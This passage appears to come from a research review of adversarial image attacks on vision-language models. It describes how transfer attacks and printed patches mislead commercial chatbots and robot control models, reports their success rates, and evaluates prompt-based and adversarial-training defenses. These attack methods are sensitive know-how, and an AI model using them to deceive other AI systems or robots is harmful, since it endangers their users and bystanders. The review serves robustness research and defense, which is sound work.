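Huang and colleagues instead combined a target picture with a target caption. The picture gives richer guidance but contains details the caption doesn't mention, and the two can push the noise in opposite directions. This happened for 15.5% of images at the first step and 83.5% near the end. Suppose the picture's direction is (3, −2) and the caption's is (0, 1). Weighting them 0.7 and 0.3 gives (2.1, −1.1), which moves away from the caption. The team's method first removes the part of the picture's direction that opposes the caption, leaving (3, 0), so the weighted sum becomes (2.1, 0.3). On GPT-4o, the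 attack's success rate rose from 82% with the picture alone to 92% with the plain sum and 96% with the correction.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents IAU-FOA, an attack that matches the attacked image to the target both as a whole and by groups of patches, giving less weight to groups without a good counterpart. It also varies the attacked image's brightness and color at every step, so that the noise doesn't depend on one way of preparing images. Without these variations, average success against six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

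### Results on recent models

Researchers typically test whether an attack succeeded by having the attacked model describe both the altered source image and the real target image. A language model then scores how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1, and a score above a set threshold counts as a success.

The table shows results for some of the newest models tested, all with a noise budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. VISTA, from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), covers parts of the source image, records how an open model's descriptions change, and concentrates the noise on the parts that matter most.

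| Attack | Model | Threshold | Image pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.3 | 1,000 | 53% |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 1,000 | 52% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.3 | 1,000 | 88% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Grok 4.7 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 97% |
| IAU-FOA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5 | 1,000 | 61% |
| IAU-FOA | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.5 | 1,000 | 81% |
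| IAU-FOA | Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 76% |
| VISTA | GPT-5 | 0.3 | 100 | 93% |
| VISTA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.3 | 100 | 81% |
| VISTA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 100 | 64% |

Success rates depend heavily on the threshold for counting an attack as successful. A version of VISTA that also queries the attacked model succeeded against GPT-5 in 97% of cases at a threshold of 0.3, 69% at 0.5 and 28% at 0.8. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 70%, 31% and 7%. Many successes at 0.3 are therefore descriptions that only partly resemble the target. But human judgments give the lower threshold some support. Three people who judged 300 of VISTA's results without seeing the automatic verdicts counted 77.7% as successes, compared with 79.3% for the automatic judge.

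A failed attack doesn't mean that the model described the source correctly, either, because the judge checks only for resemblance to the target.

Success also depends on how much the attack is allowed to change the image. With a limit of 4/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded at most 20% of the time against the three GPT-6 models tested, but 57% of the time against Grok 4.7. A limit of 16/255 makes the noise easier to see, but people who knew that some images had been altered spotted only 42% of M-Attack-V2's images.

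These figures go out of date quickly. M-Attack exceeded 90% success on GPT-4o but succeeded in only 28% of 1,000 cases on GPT-6 Astra, which the improved version raised to 53%. Results can also differ between tests of the same model. Zhao and colleagues report 58% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna in one experiment and 76% in another with what appear to be the same settings, so small differences between models mean little.

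### When a failed attack says little about the text

A model may resist a transferred image because its encoder differs from the surrogates. Zhao and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by running the same attack against three older models, using different sets of CLIP encoders as surrogates.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two encoders with 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
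| Two encoders with 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Four encoders with mixed patch sizes | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Changing the encoders raised the success rate against Claude 3.7 more than tenfold. A tester who had used only the first pair would have found the model almost immune, and might have attributed that to its instructions or its language model.

The same explanation accounts for part of the GPT-6 models' resistance. When the team added two non-CLIP surrogates, the attack's success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI keeps the encoder's design secret, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the remaining resistance comes from it.

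Models that reason before answering produce more text, but that text comes from the attacked image, like the earlier words of a caption. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against OpenAI's o3 in 98% of cases. In one example, o3 identified a suspicious area and zoomed in on it, but its final answer was still close to the target. The attack's success rate against GPT-5 was 100% with low reasoning effort and 99% with high. VISTA's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 64% normally and 60% with extended thinking.

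### Changing the prompt but not the image

To find out whether clean text helps, researchers have to keep the attacked image fixed and vary the text. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did this on a small scale, with 100 attacked images and four prompts. One was "Describe this image." The other three asked for a detailed description of the main subject, a concise description of the objects and scene, or the main visual contents.

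The success rate ranged from 90% to 93% on GPT-5, from 80% to 82% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 61% to 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rewording the request made almost no difference, even though the attacker had not optimized the image for any of these prompts.

The additive rule would predict this, because none of the four prompts contains evidence about the picture. The result does not show what happens when the prompt does contain evidence, such as a true caption or a product record, or when the operator's instructions are long. Jia and colleagues used the single prompt "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words", and Huang and colleagues used a similar one. A shopping assistant with pages of instructions might behave differently, for instance because it has to look for a price or a brand.

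A better experiment would test the same attacked image with three prompts: a bare request, long instructions that contain no evidence, and a true statement about the picture. It would also test the true statement without the image to measure text-only accuracy. If the long instructions reduced the attack's success as much as the true statement did, the benefit would have to come from something other than evidence.

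An adaptive attack, in which the attacker guesses the operator's text and optimizes the image against it on an open model, might eliminate even a large benefit. The optimization requires little computation. A faster setting of M-Attack-V2, with two crops per step, takes about 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) proposes saving more time by starting from noise that already contains information about the source and target.

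### Robots that follow clean commands

A robot's user normally gives it a command that an outsider can't change. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model to turn this command and the camera image into movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a design in which a vision encoder, a projector and a language model work much as they do in LLaVA, and another component outputs the action.

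A command to a robot mostly states the task. "Put the cup on the plate" doesn't indicate where the cup is or whether the gripper has reached it, so the robot needs the image at every step. If an attack makes the robot move the wrong way, that error also changes the scene in the next image.

Attackers can't usually edit the camera's pixels, so they place a printed patch in view. The patch covers only a limited area but may contain any pattern, so it doesn't need words, unlike the sticker in Iranmanesh and Liu's simulation. It has to keep working as the robot moves, so *When Robots Obey the Patch* optimizes a single pattern over many scenes, viewpoints and random positions.

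*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) assumes an attacker who can't alter the model, the robot's state or the instruction. The attacker wants the robot to perform a chosen action whenever a patch is visible, and optimizes that one patch over varied observations so that it transfers across scenes and tasks. Different tasks normally have different commands, so a patch that transfers across tasks would work despite changes in the clean text. One version of the attack uses the model's gradients, and another needs only its predicted actions.

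In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked robots in simulation and in the real world, and significantly reduced how often the robots completed their tasks. The attacker sees only the beginning of a run and must use the same patch until the end. The attack chooses where to put the patch based on which parts of the image the model attends to when it processes the instruction. It then designs the pattern to make the model lose track of the objects named in the instruction and to distort the robot's path. The clean command therefore helps the attacker by revealing which part of the scene matters.

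In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), an attacker can also choose which object a robot will mishandle by changing the position of a single reusable patch. The study uses the same patch against vision-language-action models and world action models, which also predict how the scene will change.

A patch that works across tasks is only indirect evidence about the effect of the command, because the scene and the required movement change along with the words. A direct test would keep the patch and the objects in place and compare "pick up the cup" with "pick up the red cup to the left of the plate". The longer command gives the cup's color and position, which could help the robot if the patch has made the cup hard to recognize, but would help less if the patch controlled the movement directly.

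Driving models raise the same problem. "Turn left at the next junction" specifies where to turn but not whether the light is red or a pedestrian is crossing. The robot experiments are only a rough guide, because a car approaches a patch at speed and its cameras capture it from much farther away. A map or a report from another sensor could supply some of the missing evidence if the attacker can't alter it too. Tests would need a text-only control, because a model that always gives the most common answer could look robust without using the image.

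## Prompt experiments: added context and query decomposition

Rewording a bare request made almost no difference to attacks on commercial models. Experiments on open models changed the prompt much more, by describing the object in the picture, warning the model about the attack, or asking several questions instead of one. These experiments provide the strongest evidence that clean text helps, but in some of them the text revealed the answer, and in others the attacker had not prepared for the new prompt.

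### Small losses on science questions

Cui and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna language model, and BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XXL. All their attacks were encoder-only, and none used the question. ScienceQA and three other question sets have no object labels to target, so they used LLaVA to generate a one-sentence caption for each image, and the attack pushed the image features away from that caption.

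The table shows LLaVA's scores under PGD. In caption retrieval, LLaVA describes the image in a sentence, and a text encoder searches the dataset's human-written captions for the closest match. TextVQA consists of questions about text in photographs.

| Task | Original image | 8/255 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption retrieval | 36.6% | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| Naming the main object | 87.5% | 48.3% | 22.6% |
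| VQA v2 | 78.4% | 64.4% | 51.2% |
| TextVQA | 62.1% | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| POPE | 85.6% | 73.1% | 59.0% |
| ScienceQA | 71.6% | 68.8% | 64.8% |

LLaVA lost almost two thirds of its caption retrieval score at 8/255 but less than 3 points on ScienceQA. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP lost more than 90% of their caption retrieval scores but only 4 to 5 points on ScienceQA. Cui and colleagues suggested that the ScienceQA losses were smaller because many questions concern something the attack did not target and because the text of a science question supplies useful context.

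The paper also contrasts LLaVA's small drop in accuracy with that of its vision encoder, whose accuracy on the ScienceQA images fell from 42.9% to 0.9% in the stronger setting. That comparison exaggerates LLaVA's robustness. The encoder's accuracy measures how often it matches an image to its caption, which the attack was designed to prevent, whereas LLaVA had to answer a science question.

### What ScienceQA measures without the image

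*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) provides the missing control by testing the same version of LLaVA on ScienceQA with and without the images. The model scored 72.2% with them and 66.5% without, so the images added about 6 points. The attack at 8/255 removed 2.8 points, roughly half of that, and the attack at 0.2 removed 6.8, slightly more than the images had added. The two studies' scores for unaltered images differ by 0.6 points, so small gaps between them mean little, but a model that ignored every image would still have looked nearly as robust as LLaVA did.

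Some ScienceQA questions, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?", don't need a picture. For 57.2% of the questions, at least six of eight language models answered correctly from the text alone. Models may also have memorized some answers. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, scored 59.5% on its own, 7 points less than LLaVA scored without images. The study attributes such gaps to test questions leaking into the multimodal training data.

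Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Cambrian-1*, found the same weakness in 23 models, each built on a different vision encoder. Removing the images lowered ScienceQA scores by less than 5 points on average. On TextVQA, the models still scored nearly 40 points above chance without images. LLaVA's 40.3% on TextVQA under the stronger attack may therefore depend very little on the pictures. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the text of a ScienceQA question is often enough to answer it.

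Their other explanation, that the attack missed what the question was about, has better support. On VQA v2, accuracy fell most on questions that begin with "what", such as "what animal" or "what color", and much less on those that begin with "is", "has" or "can". Part of this difference comes from guessing, which works better on yes/no questions. The Carlini-Wagner attack gives clearer evidence. Its stronger setting reduced the CLIP encoder's accuracy at naming the main object to 0.04%, but LLaVA, which uses the same encoder, still named the object correctly in 77.1% of cases. The prompt was a bare question, so the text cannot have supplied the answer. The attack changed how CLIP matched the image to the label but left intact most of the information that LLaVA used.

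Attacking the whole model reduces accuracy much more. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models with Architecture and Prompt Design*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) used PGD at 8/255 to attack a LLaVA model with the same 13-billion-parameter language model. Its VQA v2 accuracy fell from 75.4% to 34.5%, a loss of 41 points compared with 14 in Cui and colleagues' experiment. The attack ran for 100 steps instead of 20, which explains some of the difference, but it also targeted the model's answer.

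### A sentence that describes the right answer

To test the effect of context directly, Cui and colleagues returned to the task of naming the main object and added LLaVA's one-sentence description of the correct class to the prompt. The table compares the results with and without this description.

| Model | Description | Original image | PGD, 8/255 | APGD, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | No | 87.5% | 48.3% | 8.1% |
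| LLaVA | Yes | 93.7% | 73.6% | 37.7% |
| BLIP-2 | No | 86.5% | 28.6% | 2.4% |
| BLIP-2 | Yes | 97.7% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| InstructBLIP | No | 89.9% | 21.1% | 2.2% |
| InstructBLIP | Yes | 88.9% | 66.9% | 89.2% |

At 8/255, the sentence raised accuracy by 25 points for LLaVA, 59 for BLIP-2 and 46 for InstructBLIP. It supplied more true evidence than any other prompt change in these experiments, and the additive rule would predict this benefit.

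However, the sentence almost revealed the answer, since a general description of a sheep identifies the animal even without the word "sheep". With the sentence in the prompt, BLIP-2 did better on images that APGD had visibly damaged than on the originals, which suggests that it simply used the description. Cui and colleagues also conclude that BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP were answering from the text without using the images.

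The team did not measure accuracy with the description and no image. If BLIP-2's 98.4% is a fair estimate of it, then the weaker attack, which left BLIP-2 at 87.5%, did more harm than removing the image would have. This may be because the weaker attack produced features that resembled a different object, while the stronger one produced features that resembled nothing in particular. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models tend to follow the source they are more certain about, so a model might be more likely to disregard a meaningless image than a misleading one.

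LLaVA, by contrast, was right only 37.7% of the time under the same heavy attack, although the prompt still described the correct object. Cui and colleagues suggest that the Q-Former in the other two models blends text with image information and lets the text dominate. This could apply to InstructBLIP, but the Q-Former in the basic version of BLIP-2 processes no text, and BLIP-2 showed the effect most strongly. The models also use different vision encoders, so the attacked features may have been less misleading for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP than for LLaVA.

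Two further tests would show how the sentence affects the models' answers. One gives the models the sentence with no image, and the other adds the description of a wrong class to an unaltered photograph. If BLIP-2 named the wrong object in the second test, its high scores would reflect a tendency to repeat the prompt.

The method also has a practical problem, because an operator who knew which description to add would not need to ask what the picture shows. Adding a description makes sense only when a trustworthy record already exists, such as a shop's own entry for a product.

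### Asking about one class at a time

Cui and colleagues address this problem with query decomposition, which replaces "What is the main object?" with a separate question for each possible class and adds a description of that class to each question. If the list contains sheep, dogs and buses, the model gets three questions, one of which is whether the image contains a sheep. The system then picks the class with the most confident answer.

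Every candidate now comes with its own description, so the text doesn't favor the right one, and the model has to check the descriptions against the image. With 20 classes, a model without the image should be right only about 5% of the time, unless it picks common classes more often.

The team tested query decomposition on LLaVA by asking separately about 20 classes for each image, the correct one and 19 chosen at random. On COCO, accuracy was 98.4% on the original images and 65.3% after PGD at 8/255. On ImageNet, it was 90.6% and 58.5%. The accuracies after the attack are far above the 5% expected by chance, so the attacked images must still have contained considerable evidence about the object, which LLaVA could use when asked about each class separately. Even under APGD at 0.2, LLaVA scored 23.9% on COCO and 27.2% on ImageNet.

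The decomposition's own contribution is harder to judge. Without it, LLaVA had to name the object in its own words, and the team matched its answer to the full set of class names. Its accuracy was only 28.1% even on unaltered ImageNet photographs, so most of the improvement to 90.6% came from the short list making the task much easier, not from resistance to attacks.

The list also removes most of the attacker's successes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if an attack makes a sheep look like one particular wrong class, the chance that this class is among the 19 random alternatives is 19 in 999, or about 2%. An attacker who knew the list could push the image toward one of the classes on it. Asking LLaVA to choose from the same 20 names in a single question, without descriptions, would help separate the two effects, but Cui and colleagues did not report that comparison.

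The method needs one query per class, though the queries can run in parallel. An open question such as "What is happening here?" has no list of classes to query. Content moderation is a better fit because a policy bans a limited number of things, and the team mentions detecting illicit objects as a possible use. But most uploads contain nothing banned, so the system would need a confidence threshold for flagging an image instead of always picking the most confident class. An uploader hiding a weapon would then have to push the confidence of only one answer below the threshold.

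### Warnings, random strings and rephrased questions

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried prompt changes that add no evidence about the picture. For captioning, they put one of several texts before the usual request: a statement that the image had been adversarially perturbed, a statement that it might have been, a string of random characters, or an irrelevant sentence about clouds over an ancient city. They used 1,000 COCO photographs and computed the attacks end to end with 100 steps at 8/255.

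The next table gives CIDEr scores under APGD. In the columns marked "unprepared", the attacker computed the image for the original request. In the other columns, the attacker computed it for the prompt the model would receive.

| Text before the request | 7B model, unprepared | 7B model, prepared | 13B model, unprepared | 13B model, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.5 | – | 7.0 |
| Image has been perturbed | 54.1 | 14.6 | 114.7 | 30.1 |
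| Image could be perturbed | 91.5 | 26.6 | 113.5 | 31.2 |
| Random characters | 94.6 | 28.2 | 111.7 | 30.3 |

The two models scored 119.0 and 123.7 with unaltered photographs and the ordinary request, so the larger one recovered almost completely against an unprepared attacker. Random characters worked just as well as the warning, so the warning's meaning may not explain the recovery. The team suggests that models attend more closely to their inputs when the relationship between them is unclear. A simpler explanation is that the attacker had fitted the pixels to one exact prompt, and any change at the start of the prompt made the attack less effective.

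The results for prepared attackers support the simpler explanation. Most of the benefit disappeared once the attacker included the new text in the optimization. Some remained, especially for the larger model, but its best score was only about a quarter of normal. This also fits Malik and colleagues' finding that similar warnings hardly helped against a stronger attack.

The certain warning also cut the smaller model's score on unaltered photographs from 119.0 to 64.1, so an operator would want to use it only after something else had detected an attack.

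For VQA v2, the researchers used another language model, Mistral 7B, to rewrite each question. Simple rephrasing raised the smaller LLaVA's accuracy from 27.1% to 58.0% under PGD and from 26.7% to 48.8% under APGD. In this experiment, they put the warnings about perturbed images in Mistral's instructions for writing a longer question, and the resulting questions worked about as well as the rephrased ones. Asking for a longer question without mentioning an attack was less effective and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 70.0% to 57.1%.

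When the attacker knew the warning-based questions, the gain disappeared. Under APGD, the smaller model scored 25% to 26%, compared with 26.7% on the original questions, and the larger model scored about 30%, compared with 33.6%.

An operator could keep the wording secret or draw a new random string for every request. That would stop an attacker from fitting the image to one prompt, but question-agnostic attacks such as CroPA and QAVA don't need to know the prompt. A secret string would still need testing against those attacks, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not do.

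### A clean source that did not help

The same study compared models built from different parts, and one result bears directly on whether a clean input can protect a model. Some VLMs pass the picture through two vision encoders and give the language model both sets of features. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked a model that combines CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They altered only the copy of the picture sent to DINOv2 and gave CLIP the original.

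CLIP's features were therefore clean, and they contained plenty of evidence, since a similar model with CLIP as its only encoder reached a CIDEr score of 119.0. Yet APGD at 8/255 reduced the combined model's CIDEr score from 113.8 to 6.0 and its VQA v2 accuracy from 74.4% to 30.3%. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP helped somewhat, but the CIDEr score still fell from 125.9 to 25.2.

The clean source here was a second view of the image, not a text, so the result does not apply directly to clean text. Still, it clearly shows an attacked source overriding a clean one that was sufficient for the task. The model had always received two matching views in training, so it was never trained to handle a case where one was wrong. A VLM trained only on prompts with unaltered images may have the same weakness.

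Most other design choices had limited or mixed effects. CLIP and SigLIP withstood a one-step attack better than DINOv2 or an encoder trained on ImageNet, but under APGD, VQA v2 accuracy fell to between 21% and 30% with all four. Higher image resolution gave mixed results, as did a larger language model. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised VQA v2 accuracy under APGD from 26.7% to 33.6% but lowered the captioning score from 12.5 to 7.0. The type of language model made more difference. With the same CLIP encoder, a model built on Mistral kept 42.6% accuracy on VQA v2, while one built on Vicuna, which many open VLMs use, kept 26.7%.

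### Paraphrase, split and vote

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, combined rewording and decomposition in one defense. The name stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation. PDA needs no training and no access to the VLM's weights. In the main version for question answering, a separate language model, GPT-4.1-mini, does the work on the text:

1. **Paraphrase.** GPT-4.1-mini writes five versions of the user's question with the same meaning.
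2. **Decomposition.** It splits each version into three simpler questions about single visual facts. It does this without the image, so the attack cannot influence which questions it writes.
3. **Aggregation.** The VLM answers all 15 questions. GPT-4.1-mini combines each group of three answers into one, and the majority of the five resulting answers wins.

The paper's example breaks "Is this rice noodle soup?" into questions about whether thin noodle strands are visible, what texture and color they have, and whether there is any broth. Even if the attack has made the model deny that the dish is soup, the model may still recognize noodles and liquid. Cui and colleagues' observation about untargeted parts of the image rests on the same idea, but PDA's questions are designed to find those parts.

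Under a PGD attack at 2/255, PDA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQA v2 from 44.5% to 75.4%. That was higher than with TeCoA (68.9%) or FARE (70.3%), two defenses that retrain the vision encoder. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, from 86.2% to 87.1%. The 13-billion-parameter version improved from 59.3% to 78.7% under attack. PDA helped much less with captioning. The attack lowered a score for how well captions match human-written ones from 0.858 to 0.753, and PDA raised it only to 0.774.

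Voting alone cannot explain the gain, because it helps only if most of the answers are already correct. With five independent answers to a yes/no question, taking the majority raises accuracy from 60% to 68% but lowers it from 40% to 32%. In the team's own comparison, an earlier defense that takes ten paraphrases and aggregates the answers scored 45.2%, less than a point above no defense.

The questions themselves must therefore have made the difference. Variants of PDA that skip the decomposition, and so need less computation, scored between 58% and 65% on the same model, which suggests that splitting the question added at least 10 points. Paraphrasing did little here, which is puzzling because it doubled accuracy in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps their attack fitted the exact wording more closely.

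PDA also raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects, from 24.8% to 57.0%. But even the higher score may be little better than chance, because the paper's example from this set offers only two options, "t shirt" and "jeans". If all the questions are like that, guessing would score 50%, and the 24.8% would mean that the attack had systematically misled the model.

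### Whether the attacks on PDA were strong enough

Xu and colleagues also tested larger perturbation budgets and adaptive attacks. PDA's questions vary from run to run, so an attacker can't optimize the image for one fixed set. The adaptive attacks instead maximize the average loss over many possible paraphrases p and decompositions d:

maximize over δ: E_{p,d} [ L(f_PDA(x + δ; p, d), y) ]

At each step, the attacker samples paraphrases, decompositions or both and averages the results. The table shows accuracy on VQA v2.

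| Attack | No defense | PDA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 45% | 75% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 42% | 74% |
| PGD, 6/255 | 40% | 74% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 39% | 72% |
| Adaptive, varying paraphrases | 41% | 72% |
| Adaptive, varying decompositions | 40% | 70% |
| Adaptive, varying both | 42% | 74% |

PDA kept 70% to 74% accuracy against the adaptive attacks, whereas a warning in the prompt lost most of its benefit in the same kind of test. Taken at face value, PDA's result is the best for any defense that changes only the text.

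There is good reason to doubt that the attacks were close to the worst possible. Quadrupling the budget lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only 6 points. Such a small drop does not prove that the attack was weak, because once an attack has destroyed the image evidence, the remaining correct answers may be lucky guesses. But a strong attack can push accuracy below the level of guessing by turning "yes" into "no". In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, accuracy for the smaller LLaVA was also nearly flat, but at a lower level, falling from 28.6% at 4/255 to 24.4% at 16/255.

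The adaptive rows are more telling. The attacker designed those images to defeat PDA, yet they also reduced the undefended model's accuracy to between 40% and 42%, lower than the 45% from PGD, which attacked that model directly. The adaptive attacks appear to have used the same budget of 2/255. If so, PGD missed more harmful images within its budget. The attack that varied both paraphrases and decompositions matches the defense most closely, so it should have been the most damaging of the three, but it was the least damaging. Gradients don't pass through GPT-4.1-mini or a majority vote, so an attacker has to approximate the pipeline, and a poor approximation could explain this.

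Ovis2, another open model in the study, kept 88.0% accuracy on VQA v2 under attack with no defense. PDA's lower-compute variants raised or lowered that by less than 2 points. Either Ovis2 is very robust or the attack on it mostly failed.

Saving the attacked image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, raised LLaVA's accuracy from 45% to 68% without changing the text. Random changes to the image raised it to 70%. So a step that takes almost no computation achieved more than three quarters of PDA's gain, and the perturbations must have been fragile. Combining PDA with the random changes gave 80%, which suggests that the two methods correct partly different errors. But an attacker can optimize an image to survive JPEG compression, and the study did not test that.

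A stronger test would use a question-agnostic attack at full strength. If an attack damages the image features that every question depends on, splitting the question only produces more answers from the same damaged features. Kim and colleagues' universal perturbation, for example, left LLaVA-1.5 with almost no correct answers to vote on. Xu and colleagues included encoder-based transfer attacks, but these were weak. The undefended model still scored 75% to 79% against them, and PDA added 2 to 4 points.

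### Missing controls, cost and closed models

Xu and colleagues also did not run PDA without the image as a control, although they chose VQA v2 partly because language priors are less useful on it. GPT-4.1-mini writes the smaller questions and combines the answers, so its general knowledge could fill gaps the attack leaves. GPT-4.1-mini might even be able to guess what was in the picture from the VLM's wrong answers.

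This concern also applies to newer test sets. Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from 4,751 questions and found that at least one of five recent models answered 46% of them correctly, though some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. The image added least on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test, so a prompt defense would have almost no image-dependent accuracy to protect there.

The questions from *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* would make a better test, because open models can rarely answer them without the image. If PDA kept accuracy high on these questions, the correct answers beyond what models get without the image would have to come from the attacked image.

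The full version of PDA takes 15.5 seconds per image, compared with 4.5 seconds for the undefended model. The fastest variant, which only paraphrases and votes, takes 5.5 seconds. With Llama-3.1-8B as the helper model instead of GPT-4.1-mini, one version of PDA lowered Ovis2's accuracy under attack from 88.0% to 61.2%, so a weak helper can reduce accuracy more than the attack does.

PDA needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems. Xu and colleagues computed attacked images on LLaVA and gave them to three closed models. On VQA v2, PDA raised accuracy from 81% to 90% for GPT-5, from 82% to 88% for Claude and from 76% to 86% for Gemini. However, the study does not report these models' scores on unaltered images. On ImageNet-D, PDA raised LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered images from 62.5% to 75.8%, so it can improve answers even without an attack. The closed models may have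 gained for the same reason, especially since attacks computed on a single open model often transfer poorly to other models.

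## Training experiments: robust vision encoders and multimodal training

Adversarial training changes the vision encoder's weights to make it less vulnerable, which changing the prompt can't do. At each step, PGD searches for an image perturbation that raises the loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. This makes the encoder more robust, so an attack has less effect on the rest of the model. Researchers can also include text or the language model in this training, but either addition is worthwhile only if it provides something that a robust encoder doesn't.

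### One objective with text and one without

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, was the first such method for CLIP. It trains the image encoder φ so that an attacked photograph still matches the text for its class:

minimize over φ, maximize over δ: −log [ exp(s_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k) ], with s_k = cos( φ(x + δ), ψ(t_k) )

Here ψ is CLIP's text encoder, which stays fixed, and t_k is a phrase such as "a photo of a sheep" for class k. The loss is low when the correct class y has a much higher match score than the other classes. The images and classes come from ImageNet.

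Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses of this objective. It protects only the match with ImageNet's class names, so the features of anything else can change. It also ignores the length of the feature vector, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. For example, if training changes a photograph's vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8), every match score stays the same. But LLaVA uses the vector itself, and its language model has never received one twice as long.

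The team's own method, FARE, uses no text:

minimize over φ, maximize over δ: ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖²

φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder. The attack pushes the features away from the original clean ones, and training pulls them back. In the example above, the change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would add 3² + 4² = 25 to the loss. Staying close to the original features also preserves CLIP's match scores. The team proved that if a feature vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1.

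Both methods need only two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues trained versions of each with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

### The same model with a different encoder

The team then put these encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo without changing anything else, including the language model, projection layer and prompts. This is the cleanest comparison available for the encoder. The attacks were end to end and used several reference answers, and the team used stronger attacks on images where the first ones had failed. The table gives LLaVA's results as CIDEr scores for captions and accuracy for VQA v2.

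| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | VQA v2, clean | VQA v2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

Replacing the encoder raised the caption score under attack by 27 to 38 points. The prompt contained no evidence about the picture, so this gain must come from image evidence that survived the attack. OpenFlamingo's score also rose, from 1.1 to 22.8 with the stronger version of FARE.

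The VQA scores are harder to interpret because a model can guess some answers from the question alone. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) ran a weaker attack on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, and accuracy stayed between 34% and 35% at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A model guessing from the questions would produce a similarly flat result. A stronger set of attacks reduced accuracy to 4.3%, 0.5% and 0%, so the ability to guess does not guarantee a minimum score. If LLaVA can guess roughly 34% of the answers, then even with the robust encoders it did no better at 4/255 than it would have without the image. Testing it on the same questions without images would settle this.

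At 2/255, LLaVA with FARE kept only 35% to 41% accuracy on VQA v2, compared with 70.3% in the PDA study. This gap is further evidence that the attacks on PDA were weak.

Robust encoders were especially effective against attacks that try to force an exact sentence. All 150 attempts at 4/255 succeeded against the original encoder, but none succeeded against TeCoA or FARE trained at 4/255. The protection weakens when attacks exceed the budget used in training. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that at 16/255 such attacks succeeded 65% of the time against FARE and 27% against TeCoA.

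FARE generally did better than TeCoA, but this doesn't mean that text harms training. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, note that TeCoA had outperformed similar contrastive training without text guidance. FARE also keeps the features close to those that LLaVA's language model learned to use, so the two methods differ in more than whether they use text.

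### Training with detailed captions

A class name describes only a small part of most photographs. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, showed how this limits TeCoA, which trains on attacks guided by class names. An attack guided by the label reduced the average similarity between image and label from 0.285 to 0.120, but reduced the similarity to a detailed caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. Training on such attacks therefore does less to teach the encoder to preserve the rest of the scene.

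Their method, QT-AFT, uses captions of about 50 words, which a VLM writes before training begins. It adds a caption term to FARE's objective:

minimize over φ, maximize over δ: ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖² + 10 · L_caption

L_caption is low when the attacked image matches its own caption better than the captions of other images in the batch. The attacker therefore tries to move the image away from everything the caption mentions, and the encoder is trained to resist this.

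The team trained a fairly small CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet and tested it on 16 other image classification datasets. QT-AFT was the most robust of five methods on 12 of those datasets. The table shows average accuracy over all 16, including results with edited captions.

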